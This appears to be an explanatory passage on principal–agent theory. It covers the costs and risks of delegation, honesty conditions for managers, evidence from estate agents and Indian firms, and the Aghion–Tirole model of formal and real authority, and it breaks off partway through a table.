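# Delegation and Loss of Control: The Trade-off Between Effort Saved and Resources Diverted

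## What does a principal gain and risk by delegating?

Delegation means giving someone else a task together with some power to decide how to do it. Shareholders leave a company to its managers, voters leave lawmaking to a legislature, and the legislature leaves much of the detail to government departments. Economists and political scientists use agency theory, also called principal–agent theory, to study the trade-off in all of these relationships. Whoever delegates saves time and effort but gives up some control over the money, time or authority that goes with the task.

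Suppose a town council has $200,000 a year to spend on school supplies. The councillors have other jobs and little idea what a projector should cost, so they hire a purchasing officer, give her the budget and tell her to keep the schools stocked. The council is the *principal*, the person or body on whose behalf someone does a task. The officer is the *agent*, the person who does the task. Her *discretion* is the range of decisions she may make without approval. If she can place any order under $5,000 without approval, raising that limit to $20,000 gives her more discretion.

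In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) give the standard definition of agency as a contract under which a principal engages an agent to perform a service and hands over some decision-making authority. They thought the resulting problem was very general, and found it in universities, unions, government bureaus and even the co-authoring of their own paper.

### What the principal gains

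The most obvious gain from delegating is time. Makris (2003), in *Administrative Bureaus with Standard Operating Procedures*, starts his account of public administration from the fact that legislatures have too little time and too few resources to administer the policies they enact. Delegating therefore also lets a principal do more. A council that meets once a month cannot place a thousand orders a year, but one officer can, and three officers can place three thousand.

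A principal can also benefit from the agent's expertise, because the agent may do the job better than the principal could even with unlimited time. In *Abdication or Delegation?*, the political scientist Mathew McCubbins gives the example of patients who delegate decisions about their health to a doctor, who knows more than they do and may delegate again to a specialist. Fama and Jensen (1983) argue that organisations that separate decision-making from risk-bearing, such as companies, survive partly because each side can specialise, so people can invest their savings in a factory without knowing how to run one.

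Expertise also makes delegated work hard to supervise. A council that hires an officer because she understands the market for projectors better than it does will struggle to judge whether she paid too much for one.

### Two conditions that make it risky

Delegation becomes risky when the agent's interests differ from the principal's and the principal also cannot see everything the agent does or knows. The council could safely leave an officer unsupervised if she wanted exactly what it wanted. It could also manage an officer with quite different aims if it could observe for free everything she did and knew, because it could then pay her for doing the right thing.

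The interests of principal and agent can diverge even when both are honest. Jensen and Meckling describe a manager who owns a whole company and then sells part of it. As sole owner, he bears the full cost of every dollar the company spends on a nicer office. After he sells 5 per cent of the shares, he bears only 95 cents of each dollar, and if he keeps just a fifth of the company, he bears 20 cents. He therefore spends more of the company's money on his own comfort, even though his tastes have not changed.

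The principal cannot see everything the agent does or knows. *Hidden action* is conduct the principal cannot observe, such as whether the officer telephoned three suppliers or one. *Hidden information* is something the agent knows and the principal does not, such as the lowest price a supplier would have accepted. Economists often call hidden action "moral hazard" and hidden information "adverse selection".

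A principal can remove the problem of hidden action and still face hidden information. Makris looks at offices that run on fixed procedures, such as those that process taxes and pensions. Hidden action is a minor worry there because supervisors can easily check whether a claimant supplied the right documents and how many invoices a clerk processed in a day. But the staff still know far better than the legislature what the work needs to cost and whether new computers would speed it up.

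A principal who sees a bad decision cannot always undo it. McCubbins writes that agents cause losses when they can act without prior consent and the principal has no effective check afterwards. The US Congress may know what an agency has done and still fail to reverse it, because a new law needs the approval of both chambers and normally the president.

### Four losses that look alike

Suppose the council finds at the end of the year that the schools paid $2,000 too much for paper. There are at least four possible explanations for the overpayment, and people often confuse them.

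*Diversion* is the use of entrusted money, time, assets or authority for ends other than the principal's, as when the officer bought the paper from her brother's firm at an inflated price. Diversion includes theft, but much of it is legal. Jensen and Meckling's examples include thick carpets, purchases from friends and a bigger computer than the firm needs. A department head who seeks a larger budget than the work requires, for status or an easier life, is also diverting resources.

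*Shirking* means doing less work, or less careful work, than the principal is paying for. In this case the officer took nothing, but she renewed last year's order because comparing prices is tedious. Jensen and Meckling suspected that lost effort matters more than perks, at least in companies. A manager with a small stake may never look for a profitable new venture, and the accounts won't show the loss.

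*Policy drift* occurs when an agency chooses policies that differ from those the legislature intended. On a small scale, it occurs when a council asks for the cheapest paper and an officer buys recycled paper out of conviction. She may be working very hard, so long hours are no evidence against drift. Magazinnik's *Introduction to the American Political Process* presents a model by the political scientists Sean Gailmard and John Patty that distinguishes "slackers", who are there for the pay cheque, from "zealots", who care a great deal about policy.

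Drift is also the hardest of the four to establish, because it depends on what the legislature wanted. Magazinnik's course discusses the rule that let American women obtain contraception without a co-payment. The Department of Health and Human Services decided on that rule, though people commonly credit it to the Affordable Care Act of 2010, which left the question open. The department certainly used discretion, but its decision was drift only if Congress would have chosen otherwise.

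The last possibility is *honest error*, where the officer compared prices properly but misread a quotation. Even a perfectly loyal agent makes mistakes. The councillors would too if they did the buying themselves, and probably more of them, so only errors beyond those the principal would have made count against delegation. Makris notes that a tax office can measure its accuracy by counting processing mistakes. This is useful, but it does not distinguish mistakes caused by a careless clerk from those caused by a confusing form.

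The distinction matters because the remedies differ. An audit of payments may well catch the brother's firm but will probably miss the lazy renewal, where every invoice is genuine. A bonus for savings might correct the laziness, and training would help with misread quotations, but neither would do much about an officer who believes in recycled paper.

### Measuring a loss: estate agents

To measure any of these losses, a researcher needs to know what the agent would have done if she had acted in the principal's interests. Steven Levitt and Chad Syverson found a way to infer this in a 2008 study of American estate agents, who sell clients' homes and occasionally their own. An agent selling her own home is both principal and agent, so how she sells it is a benchmark for what she could do for a client.

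Suppose a real-estate agent keeps 1.5 per cent of the sale price. If she holds out for another $10,000, the client gets most of it, while she gets $150 for several more weeks of viewings and phone calls. She does better to persuade the client to take the first decent offer, and the client, who knows less about the market, may well believe her. Levitt and Syverson found that agents' own homes sold for about 3.7 per cent more than comparable homes and stayed on the market about nine and a half days longer. The gap was wider where agents had a larger information advantage, as the theory predicts.

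Levitt and Syverson worried that agents' homes might not be comparable to other homes, because they could be attractive in ways the data did not capture. They controlled for 61 words and phrases from the listings. In *Asymmetric or Incomplete Information about Asset Values?*, Liu, Nowak and Smith (2018) used a statistical procedure to pick out roughly 600 informative words and phrases from the remarks in property listings in each of two cities, Atlanta and Phoenix. Before controlling for this text, they found a premium of 3 to 4 per cent on agents' own homes, similar to earlier studies. After they controlled for it, the premium fell to 1.7 per cent in Phoenix and was indistinguishable from zero in Atlanta. The phrases that best predicted an agent-owned home described small improvements such as new paint and new appliances.

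This seriously challenges the original figure, although it may overcorrect. If agents repaint their own homes before a sale and do not urge their clients to do the same, the missing advice is a loss to the client, and controlling for the paint leaves that loss out of the estimate. The loss to clients in general is probably smaller than 3.7 per cent and may be close to zero in some cities.

More recent evidence suggests that the risk of delegating falls unevenly. *Aging and Housing Returns* (2025), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, reports that older sellers earn lower returns on their homes than younger ones. Poor upkeep explains part of the gap. Older sellers are also more likely to sell through "pocket listings", which keep the property off the shared database that most buyers' agents search, and the paper points to agents' interest in closing many sales quickly.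 Reforms that made private listings more transparent reduced both the use of pocket listings and the age gap in returns, as one would expect if part of the gap came from things sellers could not see.

### Adding up the cost

The loss from an agent's choices is only part of what delegation costs, since principals also spend money on preventing it. Jensen and Meckling define *agency cost* as the sum of three things:

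- **Monitoring costs** are what the principal spends on keeping the agent in line. The term covers audits and inspections, and also budget limits, operating rules and pay schemes.
- **Bonding costs** are what the agent spends to guarantee good behaviour, or to guarantee compensation if she behaves badly.
- **Residual loss** is what the principal still loses after the worthwhile monitoring and bonding have been done.

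Political scientists sometimes classify the downsides of delegation differently. McCubbins uses "agency losses" for the agent's poor choices and "agency costs" for the agent's salary and expenses, plus the cost of oversight.

Suppose the purchasing officer pays $500 a year for a fidelity bond, an insurance policy that compensates the council if she steals. The council can then buy as much auditing as it likes. The first audits find the most because they catch the crude abuses, and later ones find less and less.

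| Monitoring | Bonding | Residual loss | Agency cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $500 | $12,000 | $12,500 |
| $1,000 | $500 | $7,000 | $8,500 |
| $2,000 | $500 | $4,500 | $7,000 |
| $3,000 | $500 | $3,200 | $6,700 |
| $4,000 | $500 | $2,500 | $7,000 |
| $5,000 | $500 | $2,100 | $7,600 |

The council does best by spending $3,000 on audits, because another $1,000 would prevent only $700 of further loss. It should accept the $3,200 a year that it still loses to its officer's choices. Hiring her was worthwhile only if the time and skill she brings are worth more than her salary plus the arrangement's full $6,700 cost.

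In general, the principal wants to minimize *M + L(M)*, where *M* is spending on monitoring and *L(M)* is the loss that remains. The principal therefore adds monitoring until one more dollar of it would prevent exactly one dollar of loss, that is, until −*L′(M)* = 1. If, as Jensen and Meckling assume, each extra dollar of monitoring achieves less than the one before, the principal normally stops while *L(M)* is still above zero. Eliminating the loss entirely would make sense only if preventing the last dollar of it cost no more than a dollar. When even the first dollar of monitoring prevents less than a dollar of loss, the cheapest course is not to monitor at all.

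Evidence of waste does not by itself show bad management. Jensen and Meckling compare the critic who calls every agency cost inefficient to someone who calls the world inefficient because iron ore is not free. It is more useful to compare an arrangement with another that people could actually adopt. Their argument can be too reassuring, though, because it assumes that whoever sets up the arrangement bears its costs and so has reason to keep them down. This is true in their model, where investors expect the manager to indulge himself and pay less for their shares, so the founder who sells the shares takes the loss. An agent may even volunteer for audits or pay for a bond, because the promise raises the price that others will pay. But when a councillor neglects to check the purchasing officer, the money at stake is the taxpayers', so the councillor has less reason to find the cheapest arrangement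 in the table.

### Where the theory came from

The worry that agents will neglect their principals' interests is much older than the theory of agency. Adam Smith wrote in 1776 that company directors, as "managers rather of other people's money than of their own", would never watch over it as carefully as partners watch over theirs. Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means brought the point to a wide public in 1932 with their work on the separation of ownership and control in large corporations. Formal models came in the 1970s. According to Barry Mitnick's *Origin of the Theory of Agency* (2006), he and Stephen Ross independently proposed theories of agency at about the same time, Ross's economic and his own institutional. Mitnick has a stake in this account, but both men did publish papers on the subject in 1973. Ross's paper, *The Economic Theory of Agency*, already included the state and the governed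 among its examples, alongside employer and employee. Mitnick's version, as the University of Pittsburgh describes it, included the observation that people often prefer not to pay for perfect service, which is close to the idea of residual loss. In 1979 Bengt Holmström showed that a contract should use any measure that gives further information about the agent's effort.

Political scientists took up these tools to address their own worry that Congress had given away its powers to committees, presidents and bureaucrats. In *The Logic of Delegation* (1991), Kiewiet and McCubbins replied that how much authority a legislature delegates matters less than how well it delegates. They accepted that a legislature wanting the benefits of delegation will always lose something to its agents and use some resources to limit that loss. But they argued that Congress could still get most of what it wanted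 through how it chose its agents, wrote their instructions and had others check them.

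## When is it worth delegating to an agent who may divert resources?

The simplest model of the decision to delegate has one principal, one agent and one opportunity to steal.

Suppose a shopkeeper wants to open a second shop. Running it herself would take time that she values at $42,000 a year. She could instead hire a manager, who could earn $40,000 elsewhere. If she could be sure he was honest, hiring him would leave her $2,000 better off. But he would handle the cash and could take $1,024 a year from the till.

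She can spend money to make stealing unattractive, or she can put up with the theft. She will choose whichever is cheaper, so she should hire him if

*V* > *w* + the smaller of *C* and *L*

where *V* is the value of the time she saves, *w* is the manager's ordinary pay, *C* is the lowest cost of keeping him honest and *L* is what she loses if she tolerates the theft. She breaks even when the two sides are equal. If the manager would also run the shop better than she could, the extra profit belongs in *V*.

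### What keeps the agent honest

The usual way to work out *C* comes from *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974), which studies how a government could stop its own enforcers, such as police officers, from taking bribes. One answer is to pay them more than they could earn elsewhere, so that losing the job would leave them worse off.

The same reasoning applies to the shop. Let *D* be the amount the manager could take and *p* the probability that the shopkeeper catches him if he takes it. Let *r* be his *job rent*, which is his pay minus what he could earn elsewhere. Job rent is a kind of *agency rent*, the extra that an agent receives, above the least he would accept, because the principal cannot observe everything.

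If the shopkeeper catches him, he loses the job and has to give up the money. An honest manager therefore keeps *r* for certain. A thief ends up with *D* + *r* if he gets away with it, which happens with probability 1 − *p*, and with nothing extra if he does not. Honesty pays at least as well as theft if

*r* ≥ (1 − *p*)(*D* + *r*)

Moving the *r* terms to one side gives *pr* ≥ (1 − *p*)*D*, and dividing by *p* gives the honesty condition:

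*r* ≥ *D*(1 − *p*)/*p*

If the shopkeeper catches half of all thefts, she has to pay her agent an extra $1,024 to protect $1,024. If she catches 80 per cent, an extra $256 is enough. If she catches only 10 per cent, she has to pay him an extra $9,216.

This condition holds only if a manager who is caught has to give up what he took. He cannot give back time he spent sleeping on the job, so he gains *D* whether or not she catches him, and the condition becomes *r* ≥ *D*/*p*. At an 80 per cent chance of detection, the rent needed to deter him rises from $256 to $1,280. Shirking can therefore be more expensive to deter than theft, at least in a job that lasts only one year. In a longer job, a manager who misbehaves also risks losing the rents of all his future years, so each year's rent can be smaller.

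The manager can also post a bond of *b* dollars, which he loses if she catches him stealing. The condition then becomes *r* + *b* ≥ *D*(1 − *p*)/*p*, so each dollar of bond replaces a dollar of rent. Becker and Stigler's scheme uses this idea by having new enforcers pay an entrance fee that offsets the cost of their higher wages.

A deferred pension works in much the same way. Suppose the shopkeeper needs the manager to have $256 at stake. She could hold back $200 of his ordinary pay and return it with interest when he leaves, if she has not caught him stealing. She would then need to add only $56 of rent. The pension saves her money only because he has paid for it through lower wages. If she added the same pension to his full market pay, the pension would also be rent.

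### Deterring theft or tolerating it

The shopkeeper still has to choose how closely to watch. Suppose that catching thefts with probability *p* costs her *kp*² a year, so that doubling the chance of detection quadruples the bill. The constant *k* is what it would cost to catch every theft. It would be low in a shop with electronic tills and high in one that keeps its records in a notebook. Without a bond or a deferred pension, the total cost of keeping the manager honest is

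*D*(1 − *p*)/*p* + *kp*²

More monitoring lowers the first term and raises the second. The total is lowest where *p*³ = *D*/2*k*, or at *p* = 1 if that formula puts *p* above 1. The table shows the totals for two values of *k*.

| Chance of detection | Job rent needed | Total cost if *k* = 1,000 | Total cost if *k* = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | $1,536 | $1,696 | $2,191 |
| 0.5 | $1,024 | $1,274 | **$2,048** |
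| 0.6 | $683 | $1,043 | $2,157 |
| 0.7 | $439 | $929 | $2,446 |
| 0.8 | $256 | **$896** | $2,877 |
| 0.9 | $114 | $924 | $3,432 |
| 1.0 | $0 | $1,000 | $4,096 |

When *k* is 1,000, the shopkeeper does best to catch 80 per cent of thefts. She spends $640 on monitoring and $256 on rent, a total of $896. This is less than the $1,024 she would otherwise lose, so she should keep the manager honest. Hiring him leaves her $1,104 better off than running the shop herself.

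When *k* is 4,096, the best chance of detection is 0.5, and she would spend $1,024 on monitoring and another $1,024 on rent. Deterrence costs twice as much as the theft, so she should let him steal. She still gains $976 from hiring him. If she insisted on an honest manager, she would spend $2,048 to protect a gain of $2,000, and would do better not to hire anyone.

With this monitoring cost, deterrence is worthwhile only if *k* is less than about 1.2 times *D*. A principal may therefore sensibly ignore small thefts and police large ones. If the manager in the badly documented shop could take $8,192 instead of $1,024, catching him every time would cost $4,096, half the shopkeeper's potential loss. Deterring the theft would cost less than tolerating it, but either would cost more than the $2,000 she gains from hiring him, so she should run the second shop herself. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum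 Enforcement of Laws*, argued more generally that a society should not try to stop every crime, because enforcement is expensive.

These numbers assume, among other things, that whoever does the checking is honest and that legal fees and disruption use up anything the shopkeeper recovers from a thief. If she could recover the money at no cost, she might prefer to catch thefts without preventing them. With *k* at 1,000, she would pay no rent, catch about half of the thefts and lose a total of about $762 a year, which is less than the $896 it costs to deter them.

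The model also assumes that any manager might steal. If half of all applicants would never steal, tolerating theft costs the shopkeeper only $512 on average. Deterring theft costs as much as before, because she cannot tell which managers would steal without the rent and has to pay it to all of them.

### Why employers do not rely on bonds

The honesty condition has the odd implication that the shopkeeper should demand an enormous bond and hardly monitor at all, because monitoring costs her money and a bond costs her nothing if the manager gets it back. With *k* at 1,000, catching one theft in a hundred would cost her ten cents a year, and a bond of about $101,000 would keep the manager honest.

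Real employers spend far more on monitoring than the theory of unlimited bonds can explain. Dickens, Katz and colleagues (1989), in *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle*, noted that about 7 per cent of American private-sector workers outside farming were supervisors or inspectors, though supervisors also organise work, so not all of their pay is a cost of preventing theft. Businesses also spent some $12 billion a year on security. Bank of America employed 20 people and spent about $1 million a year to monitor the 3,500 employees of its credit card division.

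Few shop managers have $101,000 to hand over, but Dickens and colleagues thought lack of cash an insufficient explanation, because employers could still ask new workers for whatever they had, and rarely do. Workers also have good reason to distrust an employer who holds their bond, since she could falsely accuse them of theft and keep it. Sending forfeited bonds to charity would not fully solve this problem, because the employer could still threaten to forfeit the bond unless the manager worked longer hours or took a pay cut.

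The law also limits bonds. English and American courts generally refuse to enforce a contract term that makes one side pay much more than the harm it caused, such as a six-figure bond against a theft of $1,024. Pension law restricts the alternative of threatening workers with the loss of their pensions, because American employers must let workers keep their pension rights after a certain number of years. Courts usually allow an employer to dismiss a worker for misconduct, even when the worker loses valuable seniority pay. This helps explain why employers use the threat of dismissal, which deters only if the job is worth keeping.

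Dickens and colleagues suspected that morale matters most. Many people work harder than their contracts require, and they may stop doing so if their employer treats them as likely thieves. Managers are also reluctant to impose a punishment that everyone thinks is out of proportion. The evidence for this explanation is indirect and comes largely from personnel textbooks and surveys about what people consider fair. But the explanation fits the fact that large bonds are rare even where the law would probably allow modest ones.

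### When the thief pays for the theft

An employer who tolerates theft may not bear the whole loss. If everyone knows that the manager of a shop can take $1,024 a year, applicants may accept lower wages to get the job. In the extreme case, pay falls by the full $1,024 and the theft costs the shopkeeper nothing. Even a small reduction in wages can change her decision. When *k* is 1,000, deterrence saves her only $128 compared with tolerating the theft, so if applicants would accept $129 less, she should let the manager steal.

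Some perks do let an employer pay less. Dickens and colleagues give the example of staff who drink the wine left over from a company function. But pay can fall only by what the opportunity is worth to the agent, which is often much less than it costs the principal. Someone who steals stock has to find a buyer and will probably sell at a discount. Employees who collect frequent-flyer miles may book expensive flights to earn a small reward. The gap was extreme at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where staff slept in the control room. The plant's closure cost its owners about $14 million a month in replacement power, more than any wage cut could have offset.

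Lower pay also affects who applies. An honest applicant will not take a job that pays $1,024 less than the alternatives, but a thief will. The shopkeeper who counts on cheap labour may therefore hire a manager who steals more than she expected.

*D* depends partly on what the principal hands over. Li and Wu (2007), in *Allocation of Authority when a Person is not a Robot*, model an agent who works harder when he can choose his own actions, but who can also use the principal's assets for himself. General-purpose assets, such as a company car or a customer list, are much easier to divert than a machine that makes only one component. In their model, the principal does best to keep the right to monitor her assets when she delegates, which would explain why delegation and monitoring so often go together.

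### Firms that run out of relatives

If no affordable combination of pay and monitoring makes delegation worthwhile, the shopkeeper will not open the second shop. Many businesses in poor countries seem to be in this position. Their owners hire relatives as managers and stop expanding when they run out of relatives.

The best-known evidence comes from large textile firms in India. Bloom, Eifert and colleagues found in *Does Management Matter?* (2013) that the owners did not trust anyone outside the family to make decisions, so their firms grew no larger than close relatives, almost always men, could manage. Bloom (2011), in a policy brief with the same title, blamed the courts, which were so overloaded that owners could hardly ever get a manager prosecuted for fraud. In terms of the honesty condition, a manager who stole had little to lose except his job.

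Bloom and his co-authors also ran an experiment in which they gave randomly chosen plants free advice from management consultants and compared them with a control group. The study ran from 2008 to 2011 and included 17 firms, according to Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation. The consultants recommended 38 practices that had long been standard in rich countries, including formal quality control, better inventory records and performance-based pay. Treated plants went from using about a quarter of these practices to 63 per cent. Productivity rose by 17 per cent in the first year, and within three years the treated firms had opened more plants.

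The experiment bears on delegation because many of the practices produced information. In a 2010 draft of the paper, Bloom and colleagues reported that owners delegated more decisions to their plant managers after the intervention, and they attributed this to better information flow. The simple model predicts this result because an owner who can see each day how much yarn is in the storeroom will notice sooner if some disappears, which lowers *k* and makes delegation safer.

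The result is suggestive, but it deserves less weight than the productivity gains. The sample was small, and the abstract of the published version no longer lists greater delegation among the main effects. The consultants also changed many things at once, so owners may have delegated more because they could detect theft or because their managers had become better at the job. The researchers randomised advice, so the experiment cannot show what would happen if the courts worked faster.

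### From the firm to national income

If owners across an economy are reluctant to delegate, the effect on national income could be large. Akcigit, Alp and Peters (2021) built a model to estimate this effect in *Lack of Selection and Limits to Delegation*. In the model, each owner has a fixed amount of time for managing and divides it equally among the firm's products, so every new product leaves less time for the others. With their estimates, an owner who doubles the number of products without hiring anyone raises profit by only about 45 per cent.

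The owner can get round this limit by hiring outside managers. If she hires *m* units of managers' time for a product, the attention it receives becomes

*e* = *T*/*n* + *αm*

*α* measures how well delegation works. A manager who needs constant watching contributes less, so *α* is low where contracts are hard to enforce or trust is scarce. Small firms hire no managers because their owners have enough time for every product. Above a certain size, hiring becomes worthwhile, and each additional product then adds the same profit instead of less and less. If *α* halves while wages stay the same, a firm has to be nearly four times as large before it hires its first manager.

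Akcigit and his co-authors then calibrated the model by choosing its unknown numbers so that it reproduced selected facts about manufacturing in the United States and India. Outside managers make up 12.5 per cent of employees in the United States and under 2 per cent in India. The average American plant has about 43 workers, and the average Indian plant has fewer than three.

These facts alone do not show that delegation is harder in India, because Indian firms might be small for some other reason, such as a lack of credit, and so need few managers. Akcigit and colleagues therefore let the countries differ in how easily firms start and grow, and used *α* to explain only the remaining shortage of managers. They used the careers of Indian migrants to the United States to separate managers' skills from the conditions they work in, and the Indian textile experiment to estimate how much profits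 rise when management improves.

They estimated that a given manager is only about half as effective in an Indian firm as in an American one. In the model, India's income per person eventually settles at 51.7 per cent of the American level, but it would settle at 57.0 per cent if delegation worked as well in India as in the United States. They attribute 11 per cent of the income gap to poor delegation because this difference of 5.3 points is 11 per cent of the 48.3 points between India's income and the American level.

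In the model, better delegation would make the average Indian firm only about 4 per cent larger, because most new Indian firms have no potential to grow and would never need a manager. Giving American firms India's delegation problems would shrink the average American firm by about 14 per cent. The ability to delegate is worth most to firms that are otherwise ready to expand.

Theft accounts for only part of the 11 per cent, because *α* also reflects shirking, poor monitoring technology and anything else that makes an outside manager less useful. Grobovšek (2020), in *Managerial Delegation, Law Enforcement, and Aggregate Productivity*, models diversion more directly. In his model, revenue passes up through layers of middle managers, each of whom can divert a share of the money he handles. The firm discovers the theft at the end of the year and dismisses the thief, who keeps what he took.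 To prevent theft, the firm has to pay managers enough that they would rather keep their jobs.

The required premium is only about 24 per cent of what a manager could take in a year, because a manager who steals also loses his future premiums. Senior managers handle more money per person and so need larger premiums. Each layer of middle managers costs the firm 24 per cent of the revenue that layer could divert, on top of ordinary pay.

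Grobovšek used French data to estimate how much managers can divert. He followed workers who changed employers and found that those who moved into management gained a wage premium of about 11 per cent. The premium was larger in higher positions and in bigger firms, as his model predicts. To reproduce it, he had to assume that French managers could divert 2.6 per cent of the revenue they handle. A layer of managers then costs a French firm about 0.6 per cent of its revenue in premiums. With no law enforcement, managers could divert everything, and each layer would cost 24 per cent, so few firms could afford even one. Grobovšek calculates that French output would then fall by 23 per cent and the average firm would shrink from 8.6 workers to 2.5.

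Actual differences between countries are smaller. When Grobovšek matched his model to international measures of law enforcement, it explained 3 to 6 per cent of the gap in output per worker between the richest and poorest fifths of countries. This is consistent with the 11 per cent estimate, which covers every obstacle to delegation rather than weak law enforcement alone, and compares only India and the United States.

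Grobovšek's result depends on the assumption that firms must prevent all theft, which the shopkeeper's example calls into question. He acknowledges that preventing all theft may not be their best choice. Where enforcement is very weak, some firms would presumably do better to hire managers and accept the losses, so the 23 per cent figure is probably too high. The French wage premium may also have other causes. If managers earn more partly because their jobs are more stressful, they could divert less than he infers.

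### How much a calibrated model can prove

Calibration helps economists check whether an explanation is large enough to matter. The estimates from these models make it less plausible that distrust of managers explains most of India's poverty, or almost none of it. Economists can also test a calibrated model against facts they didn't use to calibrate it. Akcigit and colleagues' model implies that firms without outside managers employ 72 per cent of Indian manufacturing workers, and the actual figure is 77.5 per cent.

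However, a good fit does not show that the model has the right causes, since a different model might fit the same facts. The estimates also depend on assumptions that the data do not settle. Akcigit and colleagues' 11 per cent falls to about 3 per cent if they choose the spread of managerial talent to match the pay gap between managers and production workers, instead of the spread of pay among managers. It rises to about 21 per cent if better delegation draws 5 per cent more workers into manufacturing. Concluding that poor delegation explains a modest but real part of the gap is safer than relying on the exact figure.

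Akcigit and colleagues also looked for signs of the mechanism in firm-level data from India. Firms were more likely to hire outside managers in states where more people said that most people can be trusted, and less likely to do so when the owner had a large family. Owners with larger families also tended to have larger firms, especially in low-trust states. These correlations fit the theory, but trusting states may differ from others in many other ways. To find out how much diversion itself matters, researchers have to change the chance of detection and see how agents respond, as some have done with audits of public programmes.

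## How much control does a busy principal keep?

The shopkeeper hired a manager because she had no time to run a second shop. If she had unlimited time, it would be hard to explain why she should let him decide anything.

Suppose she lets him choose what the second shop sells. He will stock toys if he learns that many families live nearby, and stationery if he learns that few do. She could instead ask him what he has learned, and promise to order toys if he reports many families and stationery if he reports few, without changing his pay. He has no reason to lie, because a lie would only get him stock he could have chosen himself and did not want. She gets the same result while making every decision herself. She could also make other promises, and some may suit her better than anything he would choose.

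Economists call the general version of this argument the *revelation principle*. It implies that a principal who makes every decision herself, using what her agents report, can do at least as well as one who delegates. *Incentives in Hierarchies* (Mookherjee, 2009) sets out three conditions for this result: communicating and processing information must take no time, effort or money, the principal must be able to commit to a contract that covers every contingency, and the agents must not collude. Delegation can leave the principal better off only if at least one of these conditions fails.

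Mookherjee doubts that collusion gives principals a convincing reason to delegate. A stronger candidate is the principal's inability to commit to a policy. A government that has promised low inflation may later be tempted to stimulate the economy, so it hands monetary policy to an independent central bank. But if the government cannot keep its promise on inflation, it may also break a promise not to interfere with the bank.

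Costly communication is a simpler reason to delegate. Mookherjee describes a model that he, Melumad and Reichelstein published in 1992, in which agents know their own costs exactly but can send the principal only a limited number of messages. If a manager can report only "high" or "low", the principal has to treat a wide range of costs alike, whereas a manager who makes the decision himself can use the exact figure. By delegating, the principal gains flexibility and loses some control. In this model the gain is larger than the loss as long as she can monitor what the agents produce and pay each other.

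Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, instead drop the assumption of complete contracts. In their model, no one can describe the possible projects in advance, so the parties can only contract on who will choose among them. Learning about the projects also takes effort, and a busy principal has little to spare.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal authority* is the right to decide, and *real authority* is effective control over decisions. For example, shareholders have formal authority over their board, but the board may accept what the top executives want, and the executives may approve whatever their divisions propose.

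Suppose the second shop has room for one new product line, and the catalogues list dozens that look alike. One line would earn the shopkeeper the highest profit, *B*. Another would give the manager the greatest private benefit, *b*, perhaps because it is the easiest to display and reorder. At least one line would be a disaster for each of them.

*Congruence* is the degree to which the agent's favourite option also serves the principal. Aghion and Tirole measure it with *α*, the share of *B* that the shopkeeper can expect if the shop stocks the manager's favourite. They also use *β*, the share of *b* that the manager can expect if the shop stocks the shopkeeper's favourite. Both *α* and *β* are above zero and at most one.

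The shopkeeper first decides whether she or her agent will have formal authority. Both then investigate the product lines. She learns what every line is worth with probability *E* and otherwise learns nothing, and he does the same with probability *e*. Each chooses how hard to look, and a higher probability takes more effort. Whoever lacks formal authority then makes a recommendation, and the other decides.

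If the shopkeeper keeps formal authority and her search succeeds, she stocks her own favourite, whatever the manager recommends. If her search fails and his succeeds, he recommends his favourite. She knows that he is suiting himself, but she approves it because rejecting it earns her nothing and picking a line at random risks a disaster, while his favourite is worth *αB* to her on average. In this case, he has real authority. If both searches fail, the shelf stays empty.

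Their payoffs when she keeps formal authority are therefore

Shopkeeper: *EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − *g*(*E*)

Manager: *Eβb* + (1 − *E*)*eb* − *h*(*e*)

where *g*(*E*) and *h*(*e*) are the costs of their efforts. If she delegates, the manager stocks his own favourite whenever he finds it and takes her advice only when he finds nothing:

Shopkeeper: *eαB* + (1 − *e*)*EB* − *g*(*E*)

Manager: *eb* + (1 − *e*)*Eβb* − *h*(*e*)

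Each of them searches until a little more effort would cost as much as it brings in. When the shopkeeper keeps formal authority, this happens where

(1 − *αe*)*B* = *g′*(*E*) and (1 − *E*)*b* = *h′*(*e*)

The first condition means that she looks less hard when the manager is likely to find something she can live with. The second means that he looks less hard when she is likely to overrule him, because his work matters only if she learns nothing. When she delegates, the conditions become

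(1 − *e*)*B* = *g′*(*E*) and (1 − *βE*)*b* = *h′*(*e*)

No one can now overrule the manager, so he looks harder. She looks less hard, because her findings matter only when he has none.

### A worked example

Let *B* = *b* = 1 and *β* = 0.5. The shopkeeper's disutility from effort is *E*² and the manager's is *e*²/2, so the same amount of searching is harder for her than for him.

Suppose first that *α* is 0.5. If she keeps formal authority, the two conditions are 1 − 0.5*e* = 2*E* and 1 − *E* = *e*, which give *E* = 1/3 and *e* = 2/3. She expects 0.333 from her own discoveries and 0.222 from approving his, and her effort costs 0.111, so her payoff is 0.444. If she delegates, the conditions are 1 − *e* = 2*E* and 1 − 0.5*E* = *e*, which give *E* = 0 and *e* = 1. She stops looking, he always finds his favourite, and her payoff is 0.5.

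| Congruence (*α*) | Who has formal authority | *E* | *e* | Shopkeeper's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Shopkeeper | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.444 |
| 0.5 | Manager | 0 | 1 | **0.500** |
| 0.3 | Shopkeeper | 0.412 | 0.588 | **0.346** |
| 0.3 | Manager | 0 | 1 | 0.300 |

The principal should delegate when *α* is 0.5 and keep formal authority when it is 0.3. The two choices are equally good when *α* is about 0.38. The manager is certain to succeed only because of the simple cost formulas used here. Aghion and Tirole assume that certainty would take too much effort, so in their version both parties sometimes fail.

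Delegation can also make the job more attractive to the manager, which lets the shopkeeper pay him less. When both of them know what the lines are worth, the final say is worth (1 − *α*)*B* to her and (1 − *β*)*b* to him. She should hand over the decisions that matter a lot to him and little to her, such as what he wears to work. Aghion and Tirole think this fits how companies divide decisions. Headquarters usually keeps control of advertising and union negotiations, which affect the whole firm, and leaves purchasing and manufacturing to the divisions.

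A principal should also keep the decisions she already understands. If experience alone gives the shopkeeper a 60 per cent chance of knowing the best line, and the manager's favourite is worth only half as much, she gains nothing by encouraging him to look for it.

### When being busy helps

Now suppose the shopkeeper keeps formal authority but opens more shops. She has less time for each, so the cost of her effort doubles to 2*E*².

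| Shopkeeper's payoff | *α* = 0.5 | *α* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original cost of effort | 0.444 | 0.346 |
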